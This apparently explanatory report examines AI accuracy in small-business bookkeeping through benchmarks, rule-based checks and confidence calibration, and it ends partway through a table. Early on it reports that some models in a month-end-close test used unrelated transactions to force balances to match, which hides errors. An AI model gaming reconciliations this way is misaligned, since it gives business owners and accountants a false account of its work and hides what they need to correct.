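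An earlier test, AccountingBench, did include this effect. In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, gave models a year of records from a real software company and had them close the books each month, which means recording the month's activity and making the balances agree with outside records. Penrose compared the results with a certified accountant's version of the same books. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the main results. The strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month, but later in the year the difference exceeded 15%, or about half a million dollars.

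Models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, and then had difficulty correcting the errors. Penrose also reported that some used unrelated transactions to make the balances match. This is worse than leaving a visible discrepancy, because it hides the error. An owner who decided to trust the tool based on the first month's results would have been wrong about the rest of the year.

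The test covered one company, with revenue in the millions, and the models tested are well over a year old. Current models would very likely do better, but the same mechanism applies to any tool that builds on its own earlier entries, such as Xero's JAX, which learns from past transactions.

### Answers that leave something out

Saturn, a UK company that sells AI to financial advice firms, tested chatbots on the sort of questions consumers ask about pensions, mortgages, debt and inheritance tax. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that Saturn put 121 questions to each model five times. The 17 current models were right 43% of the time on average. They averaged 54% on the easiest questions, which involved no calculation, and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules with precise figures.

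To pass, an answer had to include every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. 57% of answers failed, mainly because of missing content. Answers that omitted a required figure, limit or deadline made up 18.4% of failures, and answers that were incomplete in some other way made up 37.1%. Together, these two groups were a little under a third of all answers. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. Describing the answers as "wrong 57% of the time" could therefore mislead readers into thinking that made-up facts were common.

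A correct answer can still cost the user money if it is incomplete. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI on tax work, includes the case of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which matters because home sales often fall through or run late.

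Saturn found that wrong answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones. Paid models did somewhat better than free ones, failing 49% of the time compared with 63%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time overall but only a third of the time on hard questions.

The questions covered personal finance under UK rules, and no one gave the chatbots any accounts to read. The results probably apply fairly well to sole traders, whose household and business money are closely connected, but they are weaker evidence of whether a chatbot can read a balance sheet. Saturn's customers are human advisers, who benefit when consumer chatbots look unsafe, and a standard that fails any incomplete answer helps create that impression.

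### When the models beat the accountants

The bookkeeping software company Digits reached a much more favorable conclusion in *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*. Outsourced accountants, general AI models and Digits' own product each sorted the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses into categories, and a panel of professional accountants decided the right answers. Five general models scored higher than the outsourced accountants. The best scored 81%, or 87% after Digits gave it extra tools and information. Digits' product scored 97.8%.

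The announcement doesn't include a score for the accountants, who presumably got less than 81%. They may have scored lower because, like the models, they didn't know the business and had to guess at some transactions. An owner's regular bookkeeper would know what most of the payments were for.

At 81% accuracy, a shop with 100 transactions a month would have 19 in the wrong category. The score also counts every transaction equally, so a tool that put a $40,000 loan under sales but got 99 small purchases right would score 99%. That one error would mislead an owner about the year's profit far more than a dozen miscategorized parking receipts.

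DualEntry, which also sells AI accounting software, tested 19 models on 101 tasks, including classification, bank reconciliation and closing the month. Woosung Chun, its chief financial officer, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 79.2%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 39.8%. Scores were lower on reconciliation and month-end work. But reconciliation was Claude Fable 5's best category in APEX-Accounting, so a task's name is a poor guide to how hard a particular version of it is.

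DualEntry has published other results that don't match these. *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* also covers 19 models, but none exceeds 70%, and GPT-4 gets 19.8%. Better models can't explain why GPT-4's own score doubled between the two sets, so the tasks, the instructions or the marking must have changed. DualEntry cautions that all three affect scores.

The apparent progress in Digits' tests also calls for caution, because the tests used different data. In 2025, no general model scored above 70%, Public Accountant reported, compared with 81% in the newer test. The earlier test used 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses, while the newer one used a much smaller set from four.

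### Why the headlines disagree

| Test | Task | What counts as success | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Accounting, July 2026 | Month-end work across many files | Every criterion, eight times out of eight | 2.6% |
| APEX-Accounting, July 2026 | The same | Share of criteria met | 56.4% |
| Saturn | Personal finance questions | Every required point | 61% |
| DualEntry, as reported by Chun | 101 accounting tasks | Pass or fail on each task | 79.2% |
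| Digits | Sorting 2,000 transactions | The right category | 81%, or 87% with extra tools |
| Barton | Simplified APEX tasks | Score on each attempt | 100% |

Much of the spread in accuracy scores comes from how answers are marked. Suppose each answer must include ten separate points, and a tool gets each point right 95% of the time, independently of the others. On average, it would meet 95% of the criteria, but only 60% of its answers would be completely right (0.95¹⁰). If it attempted each question eight times, it would give a completely right answer at least once for 99.9% of questions and all eight times for 1.7%. Its maker could therefore truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, even though it would fail to answer 98% of questions completely right in all eight attempts.

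A model's accuracy also depends on how much help it gets beforehand. GLM-5.2 met only 42.7% of the criteria in APEX-Accounting and failed every task at least once in eight attempts. But in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, Kurkiewicz (2026) found that the same model prepared a small UK firm's quarterly return for VAT, a sales tax, to within 7 pence of the human version. The job involved entering 59 transactions and took 68 minutes. People at the firm had already found the invoices and written notes on anything the records didn't explain. An owner who supplies that kind of information will probably get much better answers than one who uploads a single report, but many owners won't know which information is missing.

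The testers' interests seem to affect which comparison they put in the headline more than they affect the numbers. Digits ranks general models ahead of accountants and its own product ahead of both. Chun argues that AI needs software with built-in checks around it, which DualEntry sells. Digits' score for its own product deserves the most suspicion because the company designed both the test and the product.

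An owner needs to know the chance that a single answer about their own books would lead them to a bad decision, and none of these percentages measures that. For the shop's hiring decision, that chance had to be below one in eleven. A model with a modest APEX score might still be good enough, because some failed criteria would make no difference to the decision, but a model with a high score might still miss the loan. Even Claude Opus 5's perfect record in Barton's study doesn't show that it meets this limit. A model that was wrong one time in eleven would still have about a 15% chance of getting 20 attempts in a row right, and those 20 attempts covered only four tasks.

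## Checking the AI against fixed accounting rules

A language model may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. A software company can therefore use ordinary code to do the sums and then run fixed checks, which give the same result every time on the same books. *FinRule-Bench* (2026), a test of AI on accounting rules, defines such a check as a function that takes a financial table and returns true or false. One of its examples returns true if total assets equal total liabilities plus total equity.

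The studies in this section tested AI on the filings of large listed companies or on the books of invented companies. They can show how many errors the checks catch, but not what a small business owner does after reading a warning.

### The four steps

1. Code computes the figures. A program reads the ledger and works out the profit, the change in cash and the debt service coverage ratio. The model may choose which figures the question calls for, but it doesn't calculate them.
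2. Fixed checks test the figures. Code compares them with each other (does the balance sheet balance?) and with outside records (does the cash figure match the bank statement?).
3. The language model words the result. It receives the finished figures and writes a plain-language explanation around them.
4. A failed check blocks or qualifies the explanation. The tool either withholds the answer or tells the owner what didn't match and how much difference it could make.

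A model can still write down a different number from the one it received. To prevent this, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes putting a check in the software that displays the answer. The model links each number to an entry in the data, and the display software compares the two. Only numbers that match get a "verified" mark, and the model cannot add the mark itself. But the mark shows only that a number agrees with the data, so the shop's false $40,000 profit would still get one.

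For the last step, *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has three possible outcomes. It accepts an answer if every applicable check passes, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and abstains if it lacks the evidence to finish a check. Fixed rules determine the outcome, and the model can't override them. But a model still extracts the figures, with their periods and units, from the documents. Code discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the source, but it can miss a wrong period or unit.

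### Running the shop's loan through the checks

| Check | In the books | In the other record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets = liabilities + equity | Both sides rise by $8,000 | None needed | Pass |
| Cash against the bank statement | +$8,000 | +$8,000 | Pass |
| Old loan against its lender's statement | −$32,000 | −$32,000 | Pass |
| Sales against invoices or till records | $520,000 | $480,000 | Fail |
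| All borrowing against all lenders' statements | No new loan | $40,000 new loan | Fail |

The balance sheet test and the bank reconciliation pass, as before, and only a comparison with outside records of sales or borrowing will reveal the error. The new loan has no account in the books, so code that checks each loan account against outside records will find that the old loan agrees and miss the new one. To find the new loan, the tool has to start outside the books, for instance by asking the owner to list every lender. A tax return can also reveal the error, but only if someone prepared it from other records, because a return filled in by the bookkeeping software will repeat the $520,000.

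A gap between sales and invoices doesn't show what the $40,000 was, since a shop that had lost some invoices would have the same gap. Until the owner finds the loan agreement, the tool can still report that the profit is between $0 and $40,000 and the coverage ratio is between 0 and 1.25. It should not tell the owner that the shop can afford an assistant.

### What a passed check guarantees

A passed check guarantees that one relationship holds between the numbers it compares. The usefulness of the checks depends on which relationships the programmer thought to include.

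*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) altered one number at a time in the financial statements of 43 large US companies and ran 15 coded checks on the results. The checks raised no false alarms, but they caught only 52.8% of the errors. They found every error that broke a link between two statements, such as a profit figure that differed between the income statement and the cash flow statement, but only 14.2% of the errors in year-on-year comparisons. The size of an error made almost no difference under the strictest setting, because detection depended on whether a check covered the altered number.

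Adding more checks didn't solve the problem. With 30 checks, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct statement. Some of the added rules assumed that the statements listed every item. One treated spending on equipment as all of the investing cash flow, which can be wrong by more than 1,000% for a company that also buys other businesses.

Even the 52.8% figure probably overstates how well the checks work for small firms. Panda changed single numbers in finished statements, but bookkeeping software keeps the balance sheet balanced even when an entry is wrong, so the balance sheet test will almost never fail on that software's output. The test is more useful when a chatbot has written out the balance sheet as text or an owner has copied it into a spreadsheet.

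A language model asked to do the checking can flag so many correct statements that an owner would soon stop reading its warnings. Panda gave models a written checklist of accounting relationships, and nine of 14 complete runs flagged between 95% and 100% of the correct statements. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer invoices and stock, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The arithmetic was correct, but the simplified statement left out other current assets. Panda acknowledges that the checklist may have encouraged these false alarms. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, raised none.

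An AI can also copy a number correctly from a filing but attach it to the wrong thing. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents how many shares of the games company Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group, which held 2,854,645 shares in total. Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account", and it made up between 67.5% and 81.8% of the failing claims from each of the three agents they tested. This was partly because the agents' search tool sometimes failed to retrieve the documents they needed. Still, a check that only looks for the number in the source would miss every error of this kind.

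The shop's mislabeled loan is a similar error, except that the bookkeeper made it. Zhu and colleagues could detect the agents' errors because the filings and their official instructions define what each number means, but in the shop's ledger the label itself is wrong.

Guan and colleagues sorted 190 wrong answers from financial agents by cause. Only two came from arithmetic errors or a broken accounting equation, while 145 came from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and 32 from the wrong definition or method. An AI model did the sorting and no human checked it, but the result fits APEX-Accounting, where arithmetic was not the problem either. Most of this safeguard's benefit must therefore come from comparing the books with outside records.

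Blocking wrong answers can also block correct ones. Guan and colleagues ran FinVerify on 357 answers, 190 of them wrong. A language model acting as judge accepted 120 of the wrong answers, while FinVerify accepted only 21. But FinVerify also rejected 65 of the 167 correct answers and abstained on another 33, so fewer than half of the correct answers would have reached a user. Nearly a quarter of the answers it accepted were still wrong. These results may overstate how well FinVerify works, because the categories for its checks came from the same 190 errors.

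The system did far better when it had an authoritative record to check against. Guan and colleagues report that it accepted one wrong answer out of 96 and rejected 17 correct ones out of about 500 on questions about figures that US companies had filed in a standard tagged format. A small business has no such record of its accounts. Statements from its bank and lenders are the closest substitute, so a tool that can read them should need to block fewer correct answers.

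### When a model's totals don't match its own entries

Ledger code can also correct a model's mistakes without being given the right answer. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 710 sets of documents from invented businesses, including invoices, bank statements and contracts. For 480 sets, the model had to write the bookkeeping entries and then state the resulting balance sheet. The other 230 contained a deliberate contradiction, which the model was supposed to report instead of producing a balance sheet.

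Tumpati and colleagues ran each model's entries through ordinary ledger code and compared the resulting balance sheet with the correct one. GPT-5 did best, producing an exactly correct balance sheet 46.5% of the time.

| Model | Right balance sheet as stated | Right balance sheet from its entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
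| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet seven times as often as its own totals did. It recorded the transactions well enough but combined them wrongly. For four of the six models, replacing the stated balance sheet with one calculated from the entries would have raised the score by 26 to 41 percentage points. Even so, no model scored above 55%, because code can't fix missing or wrong entries.

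In a test on a smaller set of 143 records, Tumpati and colleagues also had the ledger code send the differences back to the model, for example that its stated current assets were $48,500 while its entries implied $51,300. The model then had one chance to revise. Although it was not given the correct answers, the share of exactly right balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested.

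The same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on that task fell by 52 points and Qwen's by 17. Gemini's fell by 13, which could be chance. Tumpati and colleagues think that a message about totals pushes the model to make them agree instead of checking whether the documents conflict. Matching totals would not make up for missing the contradiction between the shop's sales figure and its loan agreement. It is probably safer to look for contradictions first, keep any warnings, and then have code produce the balance sheet without asking the model to revise anything.

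Links from a figure to its source also need checking. When Gemini recorded the right account and amount, it still cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. An owner who followed such a link could see an unrelated invoice.

The models in this test are no longer the best available, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting. Gemini gave the right balance sheet about nine times in ten on the easiest sets and almost never on the hardest, which included deferred tax and bundled contracts. The easiest sets are closer to a corner shop's paperwork, with around eight to 12 documents and no foreign currency. But the test documents were clean text, and a real shop's receipts may be faded, handwritten or missing.

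### Scoring errors in money

Instead of giving AI audits a percentage score, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, priced their errors in Brazilian reais. They generated a year of tax filings, invoices and ledgers for invented companies, planted errors in them, and had AI agents look for the errors by searching the files and running tools over many steps. An agent's loss is the expected cost of the errors it missed plus the cost of chasing its false findings:

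Loss = Σ *E*(*d*; *R*, *q*) + *c* × *n*

The sum covers every error *d* that the agent missed. *E* is the expected cost of that error, which can depend on the company's annual revenue *R* and the chance *q* that the tax authority pursues it. The agent also makes *n* false findings, each costing *c*. Theodoro and Theodoro set *c* at R$250 for the hours a professional would waste on a false finding.

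Theodoro and Theodoro took the fines from Brazilian law. An error in how a filing presents its data costs 0.5% of annual revenue. Misreporting a transaction costs 5% of its value, up to 1% of revenue. An error that takes judgment to spot, such as claiming a tax credit on goods that don't qualify, costs *q* × 1.75 × its value, where *q* is the chance of having to pay and 1.75 covers the value itself plus a 75% fine. With *q* at 15%, missing a R$40,000 error of this kind costs R$10,500, as much as 42 false findings. Both *q* and *c* are assumptions, so they also tried other values.

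In the first study, each of 30 companies had one error that a rules engine could detect and one for which it had no rule. The AI agents could run the engine as an optional tool, and their instructions mentioned it. On average, the engine alone lost R$9,140 per company, an agent built on a Gemini model lost R$12,331, and one built on DeepSeek lost R$13,955. Chance could explain the difference between the engine and the Gemini agent. In roughly 40% of runs, the agents used all 60 of their tool calls without reporting anything, even the errors that the engine would have found.

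Theodoro and Theodoro then calculated that the loss would have fallen to R$5,073 if the engine had always run and the Gemini agent had only added to its findings. An explanation tool should therefore run its fixed checks every time, rather than only when the model calls them.

This study is exploratory because the agents could open a file that revealed the types of planted error, and they read it in most of the runs examined. The leak probably helped them. In a later test, closing the leak raised one model's loss from R$23,987 to R$35,155 per company.

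### Adding an agent to strong rules

In a later study, Theodoro and Theodoro used a stronger set of rules and 60 new companies. Some of the documents were available only as poor-quality scans. The rules lost R$4,514 per company when used alone on text from standard scanning software.

Adding an agent to the rules produced 9 more true findings and 123 more false ones, or about 14 false findings for each true one. The average loss fell by R$679, but this could be chance, and a few companies accounted for most of the reduction. The agent lowered the loss for nine companies and raised it for 45. On average, it helps only if a false finding costs less than about R$581. When each false finding costs R$1,500, the rules alone did clearly better.

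Using the model only to transcribe the scanned pages worked much better. With those transcripts, the same rules lost R$682 per company, compared with R$3,835 for the rules and the agent together. Losses were lower for 54 companies and higher for none.

These results are also exploratory. Before generating the companies, Theodoro and Theodoro had decided that the study could confirm a finding only if their marking program confirmed every planted error, and it confirmed 121 of 123. They also retracted two claims from earlier drafts: that an agent able to see the page images beat basic rules on bad scans, and that seeing the images helped a model more than reading the extracted text. In the original set of companies, the number of scans was a clue to whether an error was present. Both advantages disappeared once every company had the same number. They could have come from the clue, the small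 sample or chance.

The comparison also favored the rules. The agent used one inexpensive model and was instructed that rejected findings carried no penalty, which may have encouraged false alarms. The rules used the same list of keywords as the program that planted the errors. When Theodoro and Theodoro changed how four types of error appeared in another 30 companies, the rules found only 15 of 75 errors, while an agent found 46 and raised 47 false alarms. Most of the money the agent saved came from a date format that the rules couldn't read, and one more rule would fix that. But on the three types where the wording had changed, the agent found 20 of 45 errors and the rules found none. The shop could have the same problem, because a rule that looks for the word "loan" in bank deposits will miss a loan that the lender calls a "business advance".

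The price of a false alarm is different for an owner. If there are 14 false alarms for every real error found, and each leads to a $500 call to an accountant, they cost the owner $7,000 per real error. That is worth paying to avoid a $30,000 hiring mistake, but not to move a $200 phone bill into the right category. A tool could use the amount at stake to decide which doubtful items to raise with the owner and which to leave for the accountant at year-end.

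## Whether a model knows when it may be wrong

Fixed checks cover only part of an explanation. For the rest, the owner needs to know how likely the tool is to be wrong. The tool can give a figure such as "90% sure", but this is useful only if about 90% of the statements it labels that way are correct.

Researchers have tested such figures on general knowledge, exam-style problems and financial charts, but apparently not on small firms' own accounts.

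### Calibration

A well-calibrated tool that labels 200 answers "90% sure" gets about 180 of them right. A tool that gets only 150 right is 75% accurate on those answers, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

A gap that large between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy can reverse a decision. Suppose acting on a right answer gains $1,000 and acting on a wrong one loses $5,000. If the model were right 90% of the time, as it claims, acting on its answers would gain $400 on average (0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $5,000). If it is right 75% of the time, acting on them loses $500 on average.

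To score a tool across all its answers, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and average the gaps:

average gap = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. If the same tool also labelled 100 answers "60% sure" and got 60 right, its average gap over the 300 answers would be 10 points.

Besides being well calibrated, a tool's confidence figures need to rank answers, so that right ones tend to score higher than wrong ones. A tool that is right 80% of the time could label every answer "80% sure" and be perfectly calibrated, but the owner would still have to check them all to find the wrong fifth. The usual measure of ranking is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time if the figures were random.

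### Where a confidence figure comes from

The easiest way to check whether a model knows it may be wrong is to ask it how sure it is. Models tend to overstate their confidence, according to earlier research summarised in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026).

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. But ten runs on the shop's books would probably all give the same false $40,000 profit, which would look like 100% confidence. Ten runs also cost about ten times as much as one.

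Software can also use token probabilities to estimate whether a model may be wrong. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates how likely each possible next token is. But these probabilities measure how likely the wording is, which is a poor guide to accuracy. A model copying a profit of "$40,000" from an income statement will give that figure a probability near 100%, whether or not the profit is real. When "fell" and "dropped" both fit, the model splits the probability between them, which lowers the answer's average even though either word would be correct.

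The last method is a separate checker, a small model trained on right and wrong answers to predict whether a new answer is right. Many checkers use the main model's internal activity, which companies selling access to closed models usually don't expose.

Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, compared seven methods on four sets of questions about financial charts and documents. These are the results for five of them, from the lowest to the highest across the four sets:

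| Method | Average gap, in points | Wrong answers given over 80% confidence | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its own answer (Self-Probing) | 35–58 | 87–94% | 58–62% |
| Model judges whether its answer is true (P(True)) | 29–35 | 35–47% | 65–77% |
| Confidence combined across reworded questions | 25–46 | 53–63% | 62–70% |
| Trained checker (InternalInspector) | 4–23 | 1–9% | 51–62% |
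| Trained checker (BICR) | 9–15 | 2–12% | 57–69% |

With Self-Probing, around nine in ten wrong answers came with more than 80% confidence, so an owner would get almost no warning. The two trained checkers were much better calibrated, even though they were trained only on ordinary photographs. They weren't reliably better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and on Chinese documents InternalInspector did little better than chance. The best method for ranking also changed with the model and the type of question, so a software company would have to test its confidence figures on the questions its own users ask.

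BICR compares the model's internal activity on the real chart with its activity on a blank one. If the two are similar, the answer probably didn't come from the chart. An explanation tool could run a cruder version of this test by asking the question again without the accounts. If the answer to "Why did my profit fall?" stays much the same, it is probably generic.

The five models in this study were fairly small and answered 35% to 61% of the questions correctly, depending on the set. Stronger models would make fewer mistakes but might not be better at flagging the ones they make. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten methods of estimating confidence on models that reason step by step, using medical, legal, financial and other questions. The best ranking score, 67%, and the best average gap, 15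 points, came from different methods. Working through a problem at length may also make a model more confident in a flawed conclusion.

A company can correct some of a model's overconfidence by checking its past answers. If answers labelled "90% sure" turn out to be right 75% of the time, the company can relabel them "75% sure". This makes the stated confidence more accurate, but it doesn't make the model better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The correction may also fail when users start asking different kinds of questions. Intuit and Xero could run a similar check on the bookkeeping entries they treat as high confidence by counting how many an accountant later changes. The count would miss errors that nobody noticed, but it would give owners some idea of how often "high confidence" entries are right.

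### When it pays to decline

Abstention means declining to answer, or asking for more information, instead of guessing. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then declines the 25 it is least sure of, and 69 of the other 75 are right:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 69 | 6 | 75 |
| Declined | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy on the answered questions rises from 80% to 92%. The owner avoids 14 wrong answers and loses 11 right ones. Declining 25 questions at random would avoid only about five wrong answers, so much of the reduction comes from using the tool's confidence figures to choose which questions to decline.

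Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the shop's hiring decision, acting on a wrong answer would cost $30,000 and ignoring a right one would cost $3,000. If all 25 declined questions were like that, declining them would prevent $420,000 of losses and forgo $33,000 of gains. If each of those mistakes cost only $100, declining would save just $300 overall, and taking all 25 questions to an accountant at $500 each would cost $12,500. A tool should therefore decline more readily when a decision is expensive to get wrong.

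The error rate also depends on the denominator. The tool gives wrong answers to 6% of all questions, but 8% of the answers that owners see are wrong. An owner deciding whether to act on an answer needs the 8% figure.

The tool's 8% error rate appears to meet the limit of one in eleven for the hiring decision. But that rate is based on only six errors in 75 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes a way to account for this uncertainty when setting the cutoff. The developer tests the tool on questions with known answers, calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate at each possible cutoff, and chooses the cutoff that lets the tool answer the most questions while keeping that upper limit below the target. With an observed error rate of 8%, the developer would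 need well over 1,500 test answers to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in eleven. Even then, the result holds only for questions similar to those in the test.

Abstention can't make up for a weak model, either. In the chart study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that with a 5% limit on errors, the models could answer almost none of the questions in the hardest set.

### How often leading models guess

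Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. It asks short factual questions on business, law, health and other fields, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models get no documents or tools and are instructed that declining is better than giving a wrong answer (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Another AI model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

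The company then calculates a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This rate is the share of questions a model guessed wrong, out of all those it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

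It is easy to misread 59% as the share of Astra's answers that are wrong. The rate leaves out every question a model gets right, so a model that knows a lot can have a high rate and still make few mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2 is an example. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and its net score, the share right minus the share wrong, is 67. About 12% of its responses must therefore be wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of around 57%. The same arithmetic fills in the gaps for the other models:

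| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About 57% | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

The shares are approximate and may not add up to 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, after Fable 5.2, so it was probably wrong on 12% to 21% of all questions.

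Fable 5.2 has the highest net score because one wrong answer cancels one right answer in the benchmark's scoring. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, as in the hiring decision, Argon would score about 27 per 100 questions, Carbon about 12 and Fable 5.2 about −41. Argon would be the best choice for that owner, even though it answers only about half of the questions.

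The rate also depends on the model's reasoning setting. Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort, and an owner using a chatbot inside bookkeeping software may not know which setting it runs on. The term "hallucination rate" also has no standard definition. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2% and later changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis puts the same model at 50%, so it and OpenAI are evidently measuring different things. Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed questions that had become too easy and revised others, so scores from before October 2026 aren't directly comparable with current ones.

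These results concern general knowledge rather than accounts. A model that declines to guess the heating value of coke has no figure to work from. The shop's books contain a figure that looks complete, and the model would have to recognize that it may be wrong.

### Whether cautious wording means real doubt

Owners will often judge a tool's confidence from its wording, such as "clearly" or "it may be". In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) examined whether such wording matches signs of uncertainty inside the model. They tested seven models that anyone can download on problems in mathematics, science, law and general reasoning.

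For each step of a model's written reasoning, another AI model scored how decisive the language sounded, from 0 to 1. Gani and colleagues compared that score with three internal signals: the token probabilities, the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while writing), and how often ten fresh attempts at the step agreed with the original. A step's faithfulness is

*F* = 1 − |*D* − *C*|

where *D* is how decisive it sounds and *C* is the internal confidence. A step that sounds 0.95 sure when the internal signal is 0.60 scores 0.65. This differs from calibration because it ignores whether the answer is right. A model can be faithfully confident and wrong.

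The match was moderate, with overall scores mostly between 0.64 and 0.78. Decisive wording was a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B got 76% of the legal questions right and 6% of a set of very hard expert questions. Yet its wording was slightly more decisive on the hard set (0.68 compared with 0.67).

Cautious wording can mislead too. Gani and colleagues compared two models before and after training on long examples of reasoning. After the training, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, sounded much less decisive on graduate-level questions, with its score falling from 0.96 to 0.58, but its confidence as measured from hidden states rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93. An owner who took the hesitant wording seriously might reject correct answers.

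Prompts asking the models to express their uncertainty faithfully made their answers more accurate but left the match between wording and internal signals almost unchanged. A software company therefore can't assume that adding "say how sure you are" to its instructions will make a model's hedging reflect those signals.

The three internal signals also gave conflicting results for the same text. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisive wording had a correlation of 0.63 with token probabilities but only 0.10 with agreement across repeated attempts. Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single internal level of confidence for its words to match. If so, part of the difficulty is that asking whether they match assumes such a level exists. The study covered reasoning steps, though, while an owner usually reads only the final answer. It also didn't include financial accounts or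 the strongest commercial models.

### Doubt about the answer, the records and the future

Even a perfectly calibrated figure would leave the owner unsure what to do about it, because an answer about a business can be doubtful for different reasons:

| Source of doubt | Example from the shop | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | It divides a year's earnings by one month's loan payment | Having code do the sum, or asking again |
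| Incomplete or wrong records | $40,000 recorded as sales may be a loan | The loan agreement |
| The future | Sales next quarter may rise or fall | A forecast range and a cash reserve |

A better model reduces the first kind of doubt, but often it can only flag the second. The third would remain even if the model and the records were perfect.

Suppose a tool estimates that, for one shop, there is a 95% chance that its calculation is right, a 50% chance that the records are right and an 80% chance that sales hold up. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is 38%. Another shop with perfect records but very unpredictable sales could also get 38%, from 95%, 100% and 40%. The first owner should look for the loan agreement and the second should keep more cash in the bank, but neither could work that out from the combined score alone.

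Research systems already separate some of these doubts. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) separates models' refusals that cite missing information from all other refusals. The distinction is useful because an owner can act on "I need the loan agreement" but not on "I'm not sure". *FinAbstain* (2026), a system for forecasting traded assets, measures disagreement between repeated runs separately from missing evidence, but uses a single cutoff to decide whether to accept a forecast. A single cutoff is enough to decide whether to answer, but the owner should still see the reason.

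### A range for the cash forecast

A range in dollars is the best way to show uncertainty about the future. Suppose the tool has made 20 three-month cash forecasts for the shop, and in 16 of them the final balance was within $3,000 of the forecast. The tool can then add and subtract $3,000 around its next forecast to get an 80% range, which should contain the actual balance about eight times in ten. The owner can check the tool's calibration by counting how often the balance falls within the range.

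With the loan correctly recorded, the shop earns nothing over the three months and repays $8,000, so its forecast cash balance is $0. The range is from $3,000 short to $3,000 in hand, and the shop has roughly an even chance of running out of money. A forecast of "$0" alone would not show how much the owner might need to borrow.

The range should be wider for forecasts further ahead. If each quarter's errors were independent, the range for a full year would be twice as wide as for one quarter, at plus or minus $6,000. It would need to be wider still if bad quarters tend to follow each other, as they do when a shop loses a major customer. Past errors are also a poor guide after a big change, such as a new competitor opening next door.

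But the range accounts only for the uncertainty used to calculate it, so a narrow range can make a forecast from bad records look precise. Using the uncorrected books, the tool would forecast that the shop will earn $10,000 and repay $8,000, leaving $10,000 in the bank. Its range would run from $7,000 to $13,000, which doesn't overlap with the correct range.

Merging the two into one range, from $3,000 short to $13,000 in hand, would be no better. Its midpoint is $5,000, which is unlikely whether the money was a sale or a loan. The tool should show the two cases separately. Hiring the assistant would take another $7,500 over the three months:

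| If the $40,000 was | Cash after three months | With the assistant |
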